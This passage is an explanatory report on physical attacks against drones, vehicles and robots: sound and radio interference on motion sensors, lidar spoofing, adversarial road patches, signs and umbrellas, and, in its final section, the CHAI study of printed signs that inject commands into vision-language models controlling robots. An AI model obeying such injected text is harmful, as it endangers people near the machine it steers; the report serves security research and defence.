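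Designers use low-pass filters, which let slow changes through and block fast ones. A filter in the flight software can't block the false signal if it is already slow when it reaches the software. A filter in the sensor's circuit, before sampling, could remove it. However, *Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) found that many sensors had such a filter and were still vulnerable, possibly because it let through frequencies that were too high.

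Aliasing also makes the attack hard to control. If the sampling rate in the example drifts from 100 to 100.1, ten times that rate is 1,001 and the slow rocking turns into a constant rotation. The drift of 0.1 changes ε by 1 because aliasing multiplies it by n. Real sensors often resonate at a much higher multiple of the sampling rate, so even smaller drifts matter. An attacker can therefore disturb the reading fairly easily but will struggle to hold it at a chosen value.

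### Two drones and a loudspeaker

Son, Shin and colleagues at KAIST tried this on drones in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015). They first played tones to 15 types of MEMS gyroscope from a consumer speaker 10 centimetres away. Seven types resonated, some at audible frequencies, although manufacturers usually place the resonance above human hearing. In the worst case, the readings varied 31 times as much as normal. The other eight types were not necessarily safe, since the data sheets for five of them listed a resonance that the team couldn't find, perhaps because the test skipped over it.

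The team then built two drones with gyroscopes from the vulnerable group and fixed a small Bluetooth speaker 10 centimetres above the sensor. The first drone crashed in all 20 trials. Its software passed gyroscope readings to the PID controller without checking or filtering them, and the motor commands swung between their minimum and maximum. In the flight the team recorded in detail, the drone dropped at once and couldn't climb while the tone lasted, although the pilot held the throttle up. It climbed normally when the tone stopped.

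The second drone kept flying normally. Its gyroscope resonated only around the vertical axis, so the sound falsified only the heading, which the drone's magnetometer also measured. The readings for roll and pitch, which keep a drone level, stayed correct.

The measured range of this attack is therefore 10 centimetres. Son and colleagues calculated the longer distances. They found that the first drone crashed when the sound at its gyroscope reached about 108.5 decibels. As sound spreads, its level L falls with distance d according to

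L = L₀ − 20 log₁₀(d/d₀)

where L₀ is the level at a reference distance d₀. Their speaker produced 113 decibels at 10 centimetres, which gives a range of about 17 centimetres. A long-range acoustic device rated at 140 decibels at 1 metre would give 37.6 metres. Nobody flew that test. The formula leaves out wind, absorption by the air and the difficulty of aiming at a moving drone, and it assumes that the device reaches its rated level at the sensor's resonance. The figure is best read as an upper estimate for that device.

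### From shaking to steering

The false rocking in the earlier example cancels out because each half-second of rotation one way is followed by a half-second of rotation the other way. To steer a machine, an attacker has to make the two halves unequal.

*WALNUT* (Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, 2017) showed that an accelerometer's own electronics can turn vibration into a constant false reading. The amplifier cuts off the peaks of a vibration that is too strong for it, sometimes more on one side than the other. A wave that swings between −10 and +10 averages zero, but if the amplifier cuts off everything above +5, the average falls to about −1.1. The filter then smooths the wave and leaves a constant false acceleration. Of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, 13 could be controlled this way. Fifteen gave false fluctuating readings because their filters let the vibration through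 to the sampling stage.

The team also took control of a toy car driven by a phone app that responded to the phone's accelerometer. They produced false readings by playing a music file through the phone's own speaker, which was in the same case as the sensor. Tu and colleagues point out that the attack pushed the readings in only one direction, while most machines use readings in both directions. They add that Trippel's fluctuating-output attacks used exposed sensors wired to a circuit board, where an attacker could see the sampling and the data.

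Tu's own team attacked complete devices from outside. Their simpler method plays the tone loudly while the false rotation goes the desired way, and softly or not at all while it goes the other way. In the example above, this would make the false tilt grow by 3.2 degrees each second. A second method switches between two tones, one just above a multiple of the sampling rate and one just below. Each switch reverses the direction in which the false signal is changing, so the rotation that would have cancelled the tilt adds to it instead. The tilt would then grow by 6.4 degrees each second. The attacker can't see the sensor data but can work out the false reading from how the machine moves.

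Sound affected 23 of the 25 devices, and the team could control 17 to some degree. Two more allowed very limited control, and four could only be disrupted. The devices included phones, virtual-reality headsets, camera stabilisers and cordless screwdrivers, but no drones. Six were machines that balance on wheels:

| Machine | Greatest distance for any visible effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Megawheels scooter | 2.9 m | Control of wheel direction and speed |
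| Veeko 102 scooter | 2.5 m | Control of wheel direction and speed |
| Segway One S1 unicycle | 0.8 m | Slight tilt in the chosen direction |
| Segway Minilite scooter | 0.3 m | Loss of control |
| Mitu robot | 7.8 m | Driving in the chosen direction |
| MiP robot | 1.2 m | Sudden stop and fall |

Control worked only within about a half or a third of the maximum distance, so an attacker would have to stand within about 1.5 metres of the two scooters. The team tested the scooters and unicycle with their wheels off the ground and without a rider, whose movements could counter the attack. Tuning the tone by hand usually took 10 to 60 seconds. These results show that sound can control a motor's direction, but not that an attacker could steer someone riding past.

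### Why a drone is more likely to crash

Steering a flying drone with sound is harder still. Gao (2022) explains that sound aimed at one axis of a sensor also affects the others. An attacker who wants to change a drone's heading may accidentally roll or pitch it and cause a crash.

Jeong, Kim and colleagues, also at KAIST, described another obstacle for attackers in *Un-Rocking Drones* (2023). The drone they modelled responded only to false rotation slower than about 5 cycles a second, so an attacker would have to keep the false signal within that range to steer it. A gyroscope's electronics subtract the frequency at which they drive the mass from that of the attacker's tone, and the drive frequency varies with temperature, age and manufacturing differences. A tone tuned on a stationary drone would probably miss the range once the drone was flying.

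Most false signals would also fall outside the range, which raises the question of why sound makes drones crash at all. Jeong and colleagues fed false readings into PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. In a software-only simulation, the drone usually stayed in the air because its digital filter removed signals above 30 cycles a second and the controller hardly responded to most of the rest. When they ran the autopilot on a real flight computer connected to the simulator, the drone crashed every time.

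The cause was jitter, or small irregularities in the timing of the readings. The flight computer took a reading every 4 milliseconds on average. If the false signal oscillates 5,000 times a second, a timing error of just 100 microseconds is half a cycle, enough to move a reading from a peak to a trough. Jitter scatters the false signal over many frequencies, including low ones that pass through the filter. In simulation, an attack on the gyroscopes could crash the drone when jitter exceeded 80 microseconds, and an attack on the accelerometers could do so with 6 microseconds. The jitter in a 3DR Solo was about 103 microseconds.

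The team then used software to feed false readings to a real Solo hovering at 2 metres, so they did not have to aim a speaker. With the natural jitter, the drone crashed. The experiment supports their explanation of how the controller fails but does not show the distance at which real sound would work. In another test they used real sound on a flying drone, but they again attached the speaker 10 centimetres from the flight computer.

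The sensors themselves were still vulnerable. All six IMU models the team tested resonated, producing false rotation readings that peaked at 23 to 144 degrees per second, depending on the model.

### Attacking the link to the flight computer

An attacker using sound must find each sensor's resonant frequency, and a plastic cover may block the tone. *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that avoids both problems by targeting the digital link between the IMU and the flight computer. This link carries readings as high and low voltages, timed by a clock signal. Radio waves can induce extra voltages in the circuit, so the computer receives the wrong bits even when the sensor measures correctly.

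The team covered the wires, the sensor and the flight computer's circuit board with aluminium foil to find where the waves got in, and found that the board was acting as an unintended antenna. Each model of board was especially sensitive to one frequency, whichever sensor was connected, so an attacker would need to know the board but not the type of gyroscope. The interference also corrupts every reading from the IMU at once, so software can't use the accelerometer to compensate for bad gyroscope readings.

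In a shielded chamber, the attack brought down hovering drones from several metres away, but it gives the attacker no control over where a drone goes. Jang and colleagues say that the attack needs far less power than the hundreds of megawatts required for an electromagnetic pulse meant to burn out circuits, and that it leaves no permanent electrical damage.

The chamber limited what they could test. Radio regulations required it, but it also blocked GPS, as the companion page *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones* notes. A drone with a Pixhawk flight computer couldn't hover without GPS, and a DJI drone needed a height of at least 15 metres. The experiments are better evidence of the link's vulnerability than of an attacker's range outdoors.

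### Cameras and wheel sensors

Many drones measure their movement over the ground with a downward-facing camera, a method called optical flow. The software tracks how fast details move across the image and multiplies that by the drone's height to get its speed. The calculation assumes that the ground is still. In 2016, Davidson and colleagues examined how an attacker could make such a camera detect false motion.

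Suppose a drone hovers 10 metres up and someone projects a pattern onto the ground that moves east at 0.5 metres per second. The pattern moves across the drone's camera image at 0.05 radians per second, so the software calculates that the drone is drifting west at 0.5 metres per second. To correct this, the controller flies the drone east until the pattern stands still in the image. The drone therefore follows the pattern, whereas a false GPS shift to the east would send it west.

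This gives the attacker a simple way to steer the drone without finding a resonance. But the pattern has to stand out against daylight and fill most of the camera's view, which covers more ground as the drone climbs. A drone that also has a good satellite fix can detect that it disagrees with the camera. Light can deceive laser scanners too, but that gives the machine a false reading of its surroundings rather than of its own motion.

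Magnetic interference can similarly disrupt a car's anti-lock brakes. The braking system measures each wheel's speed with a magnetic sensor and briefly releases the brake if a wheel is about to lock. According to Son and colleagues, Shoukry's team placed a magnetic actuator near such a sensor in 2013 and falsified the wheel speed. A false signal can make a rolling wheel appear locked, so that the system releases a brake the driver needs, or hide a real lock, so that the wheel skids. The attacker has to get a device very close to the wheel, but doesn't need access to the car's computer.

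### Shielding, sampling and spare sensors

Covering the sensor is the most direct defence against sound. Son and colleagues placed paper, acrylic, aluminium and foam between the speaker and a gyroscope, and the materials performed about equally well. The false signal fell to 24, 16 and 60 per cent of its original strength on the three axes. In their simulation, 37 per cent was enough to drive all the motor commands to their limits, so the covers would have brought the signal below that level on two axes but not the third.

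Tu and colleagues cite tests in which 12 millimetres of metal-fibre cloth easily reduced the noise by 65 per cent and at best by 90 per cent. Covers add bulk, and the heat they trap can affect the sensor's accuracy. A plastic cover would not block radio interference, which requires conductive shielding around the circuit board and its connections.

Changing when a sensor is sampled makes it harder for an attacker to steer its output. Trippel and colleagues proposed reading the sensor at random moments, so that aliasing can't produce a steady signal, or averaging two readings taken half a vibration cycle apart. The vibration shifts those two readings by opposite amounts, so averaging cancels the error. Tu and colleagues object that both methods make normal readings less accurate, and suggest varying the sampling rate instead.

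A more serious objection to random sampling, from Jeong and colleagues, is that it acts like deliberate jitter and spreads the false signal into the low frequencies that make a drone crash. This could be acceptable for a wheeled robot that merely stops when its readings turn noisy, but a drone would fall instead of being steered by the attacker.

Extra sensors help if the attack doesn't affect them all. The magnetometer saved the second KAIST drone, and the autopilot that Kim and colleagues tested could switch away from one or two bad gyroscopes. Using different sensor models doesn't guarantee protection, though. Jeong's flight computer had two IMUs whose gyroscopes resonated at different frequencies, so the drone could fly on one while sound corrupted the other. But their accelerometers resonated at similar frequencies, and the same tone disturbed both. Spare IMUs also do little against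 radio interference if they all send their readings through the same vulnerable board.

Jeong and colleagues therefore tried to repair the readings. Their program, UnRocker, uses a denoising autoencoder, a neural network trained on pairs of corrupted and clean signals to reproduce the clean one. It processes about a second of readings at a time and needs no other sensor. In simulated flights with the strongest false rotation, it cut the typical error from 162 degrees per second to between 0.7 and 17, depending on the drone and axis. In a test with real sound on a flying drone, it cut the error from 41 degrees per second to 2.5, but the drone was using its unaffected second IMU to fly, and the team repaired the corrupted recording afterwards.

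Repairing readings during flight was only partly successful. Jeong and colleagues ran the autopilot on a real flight computer, simulated the flight and sent the readings to a separate server for repair. With false accelerometer readings, the drone visited all its waypoints. With false gyroscope readings, it recovered briefly and then crashed. The controller could tolerate a delay of 2.8 seconds in the accelerometer data but only 24 milliseconds in the gyroscope data, and the link to the server took 30 milliseconds. With that delay, even clean gyroscope readings made the drone unstable. The team expects a processor on board the drone to remove most of the delay, but did not test one.

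## Can a doctored scene steer a vehicle that relies on cameras or lidar?

A vehicle detects its surroundings with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. An attacker can falsify the scene with a printed pattern, a mirror or a beam of light while the gyroscopes and satellite receiver keep working normally. The vehicle's software then detects a lane or object that isn't there, misses one that is, or misjudges a distance. The vehicle moves wrongly only if the error carries through planning and control, which many experiments don't test.

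### Computing a misleading pattern

A vision model is a function F that turns an image x into an output, such as a box around a stop sign. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a loss L, which measures how far the output is from the right answer. An attacker leaves those numbers alone and adjusts the image instead, to bring the output close to a wrong answer y*. In the digital version, they look for a small change δ:

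minimise L(F(x + δ), y*), with no pixel of δ larger than ε

The limit ε keeps the change too faint for a person to notice, and the altered image x + δ is called an adversarial example. An attacker with full access to the model can calculate which way to change each pixel and repeat the calculation thousands of times.

This doesn't carry over directly to a printed pattern. The attacker controls only part of the image, and that part keeps changing. A sign looks five times as tall from 10 metres as from 50, so fine detail that works close up disappears at a distance. Shadows, a tilted camera and the printer's ink alter it further. The attacker therefore looks for a pattern A that works on average over many random views T:

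minimise E_T [ L(F(x with T(A) pasted in), y*) ]

In *FlyTrap*, a study of drones that follow people, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used a method called expectation over transformation, randomly tilting and rotating their simulated pattern and varying its brightness, contrast and colour. They also penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels to keep the pattern printable.

An attacker without access to the vehicle's model can compute the pattern on a similar model and hope that it transfers. It often doesn't.

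### From a lane line to the steering wheel

A lane-keeping system detects the lane lines in a camera image, plots a path midway between them and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. If the detected lines bend left, the car steers left.

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, reported that stickers on the road had made a Tesla enter the oncoming lane. The lab had first found that Autopilot coped well with imperfect lane markings, according to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*. Three small stickers were then enough to create a false lane. A system that accepts worn and broken lines may also accept faint marks that aren't lines. Tesla replied that "a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time".

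Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, objected that the stickers were on a stretch of road without lane lines, where lane keeping isn't meant to operate. They designed a large grey patch that looks like a dirty road repair and leaves the real lane lines visible.

A single misleading image would barely move the car. The researchers tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that limits how fast the steering can change. One bad image can turn the steering by at most 1.25 degrees before the next image arrives, which moves a car at 45 mph sideways by 0.3 millimetres. The car has to move 735 millimetres to leave a highway lane, so the patch must work in image after image, even though the camera's view of it changes as the car turns. The researchers therefore simulated the car's motion and redrew each view to match, so that the pattern would keep working along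 the path it made the car take.

In tests on 80 scenarios from recorded drives, the patch took the car out of its lane at least 97.5 per cent of the time. This took 0.9 seconds or less on average, compared with the 2.5 seconds or so that drivers need to react to a road hazard. A patch 36 metres long always worked, while one of 12 metres worked in 66 per cent of scenarios. False lane lines painted along 12 metres of road worked in 2.5 per cent.

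These results come from patches added digitally to the recordings. The team tested a printed patch only on a paper road at one-twelfth scale, where it produced a steering angle of 24.5 degrees, compared with a predicted 23.4. In a real Toyota Camry, they fed the false lane lines directly into the software. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs. Its collision warning sounded in five of them, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency braking never activated. Each stage of the attack worked when tested separately, but the team didn't drive a car over a full-size patch.

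### Adding and erasing objects in lidar

Errors in detecting objects mostly affect braking. A false obstacle in the vehicle's path makes the planner stop, and failing to detect a real one lets the vehicle drive into it.

Lidar calculates the distance to an object from the time t that a laser pulse takes to return:

d = ct / 2

A false pulse that reaches a lidar 10 nanoseconds before the true echo makes the object appear 1.5 metres closer. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes how Petit's team first added false points by recording a lidar's pulses and sending them back. A replayed pulse always arrives late, so these points could only appear further away than the attacker. To make an obstacle appear right in front of a car, the attacker has to send the pulse early, which means predicting when and where the lidar will fire next. Cao and colleagues, in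 *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), then studied how false points affect the learned software that detects objects.

For years, experiments were limited to short distances and low speeds. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) lists no earlier test from more than 15 metres away or against a vehicle moving faster than 5 km/h. Meanwhile, manufacturers began to randomise the timing of the pulses, originally to stop lidars interfering with each other. This also makes spoofing harder, because attackers need to predict the next pulse to place false points accurately.

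An attacker can erase an object without that accuracy by flooding the receiver with so many pulses that the real echoes are lost among the false ones. Some newer lidars counter this with pulse fingerprinting. They send pulses in pairs, vary the gap within each pair and reject returns with the wrong gap. Flooding two such lidars erased at most about 20 per cent of the points.

A flood of pulses sometimes matches the right gap by chance. A denser flood matches it more often but overheats the attacker's laser. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues avoided the overheating by detecting the lidar's beam and firing only while it swept across the target, which let the laser cool in between. Their attack erased 96 to 100 per cent of the points across a 20-degree field, wide enough to hide a pedestrian.

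The team then attacked a lidar on a moving car, using an infrared camera to aim from up to 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, ordinary flooding hid a pedestrian from one newer lidar at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at that speed, not counting reaction time. The improved attack on a fingerprinting lidar worked every time beyond 40 metres but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. The detection software missed the pedestrian about half the time at that closer range even without an attack, so the result there is little evidence that the attack worked.

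Self-driving software wasn't controlling the car in those runs, so the evidence at 60 km/h covers only detection. To test the whole chain from detection to driving, the team used a small experimental vehicle with an older lidar and Autoware, an open-source driving system. It normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the inflatable car in a test limited to 5 km/h. A false wall made the vehicle stop from 15 km/h.

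Some vehicles also use lidar to find their position by matching the scan to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes an attack that produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in three popular matching algorithms on real ground vehicles. How far such an error moves the vehicle depends partly on its other position sensors.

### Mirrors and projected images

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that an attacker can add or remove objects with an ordinary mirror. Lidar software calculates positions as if each pulse travelled out and back in a straight line. A mirror deflects the pulse to the side, so whatever the pulse hits next appears to be behind the mirror, and the mirror's own surface may not appear at all. In the study, mirrors disrupted Autoware's object detection and caused hazardous driving, and the CARLA driving simulator was used to test different arrangements.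 Pulse fingerprinting would not help, because the returning pulses are the lidar's own.

A projected image can fool a camera-based system. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment in which a projected traffic sign passed for a real one. The projection leaves nothing behind when the attacker switches it off, but Xie and colleagues point out that the method depends on the lighting and needs a flat surface nearby. It is therefore poorly suited to outdoor use in daylight.

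### Pulling a drone closer

Many consumer drones can follow a person at a fixed distance while filming. The software draws a box around the person in each image, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, as it does when the person walks away, the drone moves closer.

Xie and colleagues exploited this with a patterned umbrella, which the person being followed opens and points at the drone. The pattern makes the software draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. An object of length s at distance d has a length in the image of

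p = fs / d

where f is the camera's focal length. Suppose the drone starts at distance d₀ from a person of size s_h. The umbrella has size s_u, and the pattern shrinks the box to a fraction r of it. The drone advances until the box is as large as the person was at the start:

f·s_u·r / d = f·s_h / d₀, so d = r·d₀·(s_u / s_h)

If the umbrella is as large as the person and r is one half, a drone that starts 12 metres away stops at 6. To bring it closer, the team computed patterns containing smaller and smaller structures. As the drone approaches, its camera picks up finer detail, which shrinks the box again and draws the drone closer.

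This worked in all the trials against two tracking models that the team had full access to, and the final distance was under half a metre. Patterns without the nested structure never brought the drone that close. In these trials, an experimenter carried the drone forwards by hand until the box returned to its original size.

The team also flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without access to their software. Only one of the printed umbrellas worked. Its pattern looked roughly like a standing person and had no nested structure.

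| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Within 9 m in 60% of flights, within 6 m in 30%, no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crashed in 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Crashed in 80% |

The team demonstrated that nine metres is close enough to catch a drone with a net gun. The two lighter drones had much less distance to cover, so their crash rates don't show that an umbrella could pull them in from far away. But a printed pattern did change where these commercial drones went while they were flying under their own control. Unlike a GPS spoofer, the attacker doesn't have to keep adjusting a signal, because the drone steers by the umbrella itself.

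### Why a fooled model may leave the vehicle on course

Cars have more ways to tolerate an error, as tests of traffic-sign attacks show. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack on a commercial car's sign reader, and later studies reported high success rates, mostly on academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks worked on commercial cars.

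Researchers reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign with stickers and computed each pattern on two different models. They then drove four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years past doctored stop signs and speed-limit signs, testing each car only on the signs it could read. Of the 30 combinations, each run three times, only two worked (6.7 per cent). Both involved a stop sign and the same car, and both worked in all three runs. In the original papers, the average success rate was 51.6 per cent when a pattern was moved to a different model.

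Wang and colleagues think one reason is that the cars store signs they have detected. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign correctly. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

With such a memory, hiding a sign means fooling the detector at every moment when it could recognise the sign. A false sign needs to fool it only once. If there are m such moments and the attack works at each with probability f, then

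P(hide) = fᵐ and P(appear) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f at one half and m at 5, hiding works 3 per cent of the time and a false sign 97 per cent. Wang and colleagues rescored the three hiding methods this way, against the models that each was designed for:

| Method | Average success per image | Success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

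The formula treats each moment as independent, so it probably underestimates the attacker's chance of success, since a pattern that works at 20 metres is likely to work at 19 as well. Memory can't be the whole explanation for the failed attacks either, because the car that the stickers fooled had a memory for stop signs, and the one car without a memory resisted every attack. A simpler explanation may be that the patterns didn't transfer to software the attacker had never examined.

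The test speed of 5 mph also made the attack harder, because it gave the detector far more chances to recognise a sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign at that speed, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph. On the real cars, the team tested only attacks that hide signs. They calculated that making a car detect a false sign should be much easier, and that a projector would need to show one for only a moment.

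Even a successful attack on a sign reader may change only a symbol on the dashboard. In many cars the driver still decides whether to brake, though some systems respond to signs automatically. (A robot run by a language model may also obey words on a sign, which is a different weakness.)

Combining sensors can keep other errors from causing a collision. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2025 review, describes how erasing an object from lidar data leads to a collision. The vehicle has to rely mainly on lidar when it combines its sensors, and the attack has to keep working on a moving target until it is close. A camera that still detects a pedestrian erased from the lidar data may prevent the collision. In the Camry test, by contrast, the lane-departure warning did not go off because it used the same false lane lines as the steering.

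Tesla's argument that the driver can take over is sound when the error develops slowly. It is much weaker if a car leaves its lane in under a second, and it doesn't apply to a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. The small drones in the umbrella tests had few of these safeguards. They judged distance from the size of one box, and Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter models lacked the Mini 4 Pro's tracking checks.

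### Defences against an attacker who knows them

The simplest defence is to clean up the image before the model processes it. Sato, Shen and colleagues tried five methods against their road patch, including compression, blurring and added noise. Each method stopped the attack when applied strongly enough, but at that strength the car could no longer keep its lane on a normal road. At settings that left normal driving intact, the attack still worked at least 99 per cent of the time. These methods target faint digital changes to an image, not plainly visible physical changes such as a patch on the road.

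Consistency checks flag results that don't fit together. PercepGuard checks whether a box changes over time as a box around a pedestrian would. It raised an alarm in 60.7 per cent of cases against the basic umbrella pattern, but only 2.8 per cent after Xie and colleagues recomputed the pattern to give the box a human shape. VOGUES compares the tracker with a separate object detector and a model that estimates the person's pose. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8 to 52.4 per cent when the pattern was designed to fool all three models, which was below the 66.3 per cent for a plain umbrella. VisionGuard monitors whether the drone's own movement is plausible. In simulation it missed the attack at every setting tried, because the drone approached smoothly.

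When attacks were adapted to avoid the first two checks, their success rates mostly stayed within 10 percentage points of the originals. But the attacker needed full access to the tracker and, for VOGUES, to a detector and a pose model as well. The commercial drone tests did not include the adapted patterns. The checks therefore still make an attack harder, especially if the manufacturer keeps its models private.

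Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to a model's training data, is harder to judge because it is untested on drones that follow people. Existing methods mostly protect models that classify images, and Xie and colleagues knew of none for models that track a single object.

Randomising the lidar's pulses is the defence with the best record, at least against false objects. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which describes a newer attack on lidar positioning, recommends it as a countermeasure and says that the attacker needs to know the lidar's scan pattern. It works less well against attacks that erase real objects. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites earlier findings that none of the protections in current lidars can prevent serious failures such as a missed pedestrian. It proposes rebuilding the scene from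 the full light signal that the sensor receives, because false points look just like real ones once the lidar has reduced that signal to distances.

The other approach is to improve the fingerprints. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a lidar chip designed to resist an attacker who may know how the defence works but can't predict the random values chosen for each shot. According to Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, manufacturers have kept fingerprints simple because more pulses per measurement mean more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, and splitting the same power among more pulses shortens the lidar's range. Even a good fingerprint can't recover an echo that the flood has drowned out. It can only show that the vehicle has no reliable measurement in that direction, and the vehicle then has to slow down or rely on another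 sensor.

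## Can written or spoken words redirect a robot run by a language model?

A doctored lane line or traffic sign works by making a vision model misread the scene. Some robots now run on models that also read text and process speech, so an attacker has a simpler option. The attacker can place text or symbols in the scene that the model reads correctly and treats as an instruction. Researchers call this visual prompt injection.

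### The model plans and the controller moves

Large language models are generally too slow to keep a drone level or a robot dog on its feet, so designers leave that to a conventional controller. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, chooses a goal or the next step, and the controller carries it out. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes this arrangement on Spot, a four-legged robot. The model can only make Spot go to a location, take a picture, or identify, grasp and put down an object. A small script for each action converts the model's output into Spot's ordinary commands.

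With this design, an attacker who can only influence the model can't make Spot fall by moving a single joint, but could send it to the wrong place. Write p for the written task, I for the camera image and f for the model. The model's output is

y = f(p, I)

The controller turns y into a set point r(y), and the robot settles at

x = r(y)

In the worked example of the hovering drone, the attacker added a bias b to the position estimate. A misleading sign changes r instead. The sensor readings are all correct, so a detector that looks for false readings will miss the attack. The controller also works correctly, but it takes the robot to the wrong place because r is wrong.

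### How CHAI designs a sign

*CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"; Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this attack. The attacker in the study can put up a poster or a screen but can't touch the robot or its software. The attacker can also test signs on the same model beforehand, and knows the task and the manufacturer's standing instructions to the model. Burbano and colleagues argue that product documents and leaks often reveal those instructions. Keeping them private would make the attack harder.

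A sign with a written order often fails to redirect a robot. In one example, a driving model did not follow two signs that told it to go ahead while pedestrians were crossing. Changing the colours of one sign, but not its wording, made the model follow it.

The team therefore searched for wording and appearance together. Let π stand for one combination of wording, letter colour and background colour, and let g(I; π) be the image I with that sign in it. Given n images of the scene and an output y* that the attacker wants, the search is

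maximise over π: Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ; π)) = y* ]

The term 1[…] equals one when the model gives the answer the attacker wants and zero otherwise, so the sum counts the images on which the sign works. Like a printed patch, the sign has to work from many views. Signs designed for a single image worked 84 per cent of the time on the images used to design them, but 48 per cent of the time on new ones.

There are too many possible phrases to try them all, and the attacker can't see inside the model to calculate which change would help. The team had a second language model suggest short phrases, told it which ones had worked and asked for more until they had ten. An optimiser then tried random combinations of phrase and colour, kept the most successful and tried similar ones next.

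### Landing, driving and tracking

The team tested the signs on three tasks. In the first, a drone has to make an emergency landing and uses the model to decide which of two roofs is safe. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded one. In the second, a driving system called DriveLM sends the model a series of questions about images from six cameras and then chooses an action. The attacker wants that action to be unsafe. In the third, a drone searches for a particular police car. Its tracking system, CloudTrack, finds possible cars and uses the model to pick the one that fits the description. The attacker puts a sign on an ordinary car.

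Burbano and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller model, InternVL2.5 8B, which anyone can download. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer.

| Task | Model | No sign, new images | Sign, images used to design it | Sign, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
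| Driving | InternVL | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

In the driving task, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o almost never made the error without a sign, but it followed the signs more often than InternVL on new images. The team thinks this is because GPT-4o reads text better. If so, models that read better could be easier to attack, though two models are not much evidence for a trend.

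Wording mattered more than colour. In the landing task with GPT-4o, poorly chosen words in optimised colours worked 6 per cent of the time, well-chosen words in plain colours 26 per cent, and the full method 73 per cent. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the driving examples, which would help an attacker avoid alarming passers-by. Simulated rain had little effect on the attack's success rate against GPT-4o in the landing task but lowered it to 80 per cent in the tracking task.

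The team also tried an ordinary adversarial patch in the landing task, using a third model, LLaVA. The patch worked 10 per cent of the time when it covered 5.5 per cent of the image and 40 per cent of the time when it covered 64 per cent, but a patch that large would be impractical outdoors.

All these figures measure answers to still images. To test whether a wrong answer would move a machine, the team connected the landing system to AirSim, a drone simulator, so that the drone flew where the model chose. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on a roof strewn with debris in 92 per cent of runs when that roof had a sign on it.

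In a more limited test on a real vehicle, a small robotic car faced a second one blocking its way, and the correct command was to stop. The researchers printed their signs and photographed them through the car's camera in different positions and lighting. GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 88 per cent of cases when the sign was on the other car and 93 per cent when it stood to the side, compared with 4 per cent without a sign. For InternVL, the figures were 54 and 42 per cent, compared with 17 per cent without a sign. These are rates of commands to proceed, not of collisions. They show that a printed sign can still work in poor lighting and at an awkward camera angle, but give little evidence of whether the car would have kept moving as its view changed.

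According to its written reasoning, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision if the car moved forward, but told the car to proceed because it interpreted the sign to mean that moving was safe. Better object detection wouldn't have fixed this error.

### Why the robot can't simply ignore text

Burbano and colleagues discuss defences but report no tests of them. They suggest filtering text out of the image or checking the model's output for injected commands. They also suggest training models to resist such signs and adapting methods that can prove a model safe against patches of a limited size.

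The simplest defences would be to stop the robot reading signs or to make it accept instructions only from authenticated people. Burbano and colleagues think these could work in a closed setting such as a home, where the robot knows who may give it orders. But a car on a public road has to respond to strangers, including a construction worker holding up a temporary sign. The team concludes that the robot must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and task. That requirement is sensible, but the robot would be making the judgement with the same model that the sign had misled.

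### Speaking to a robot dog

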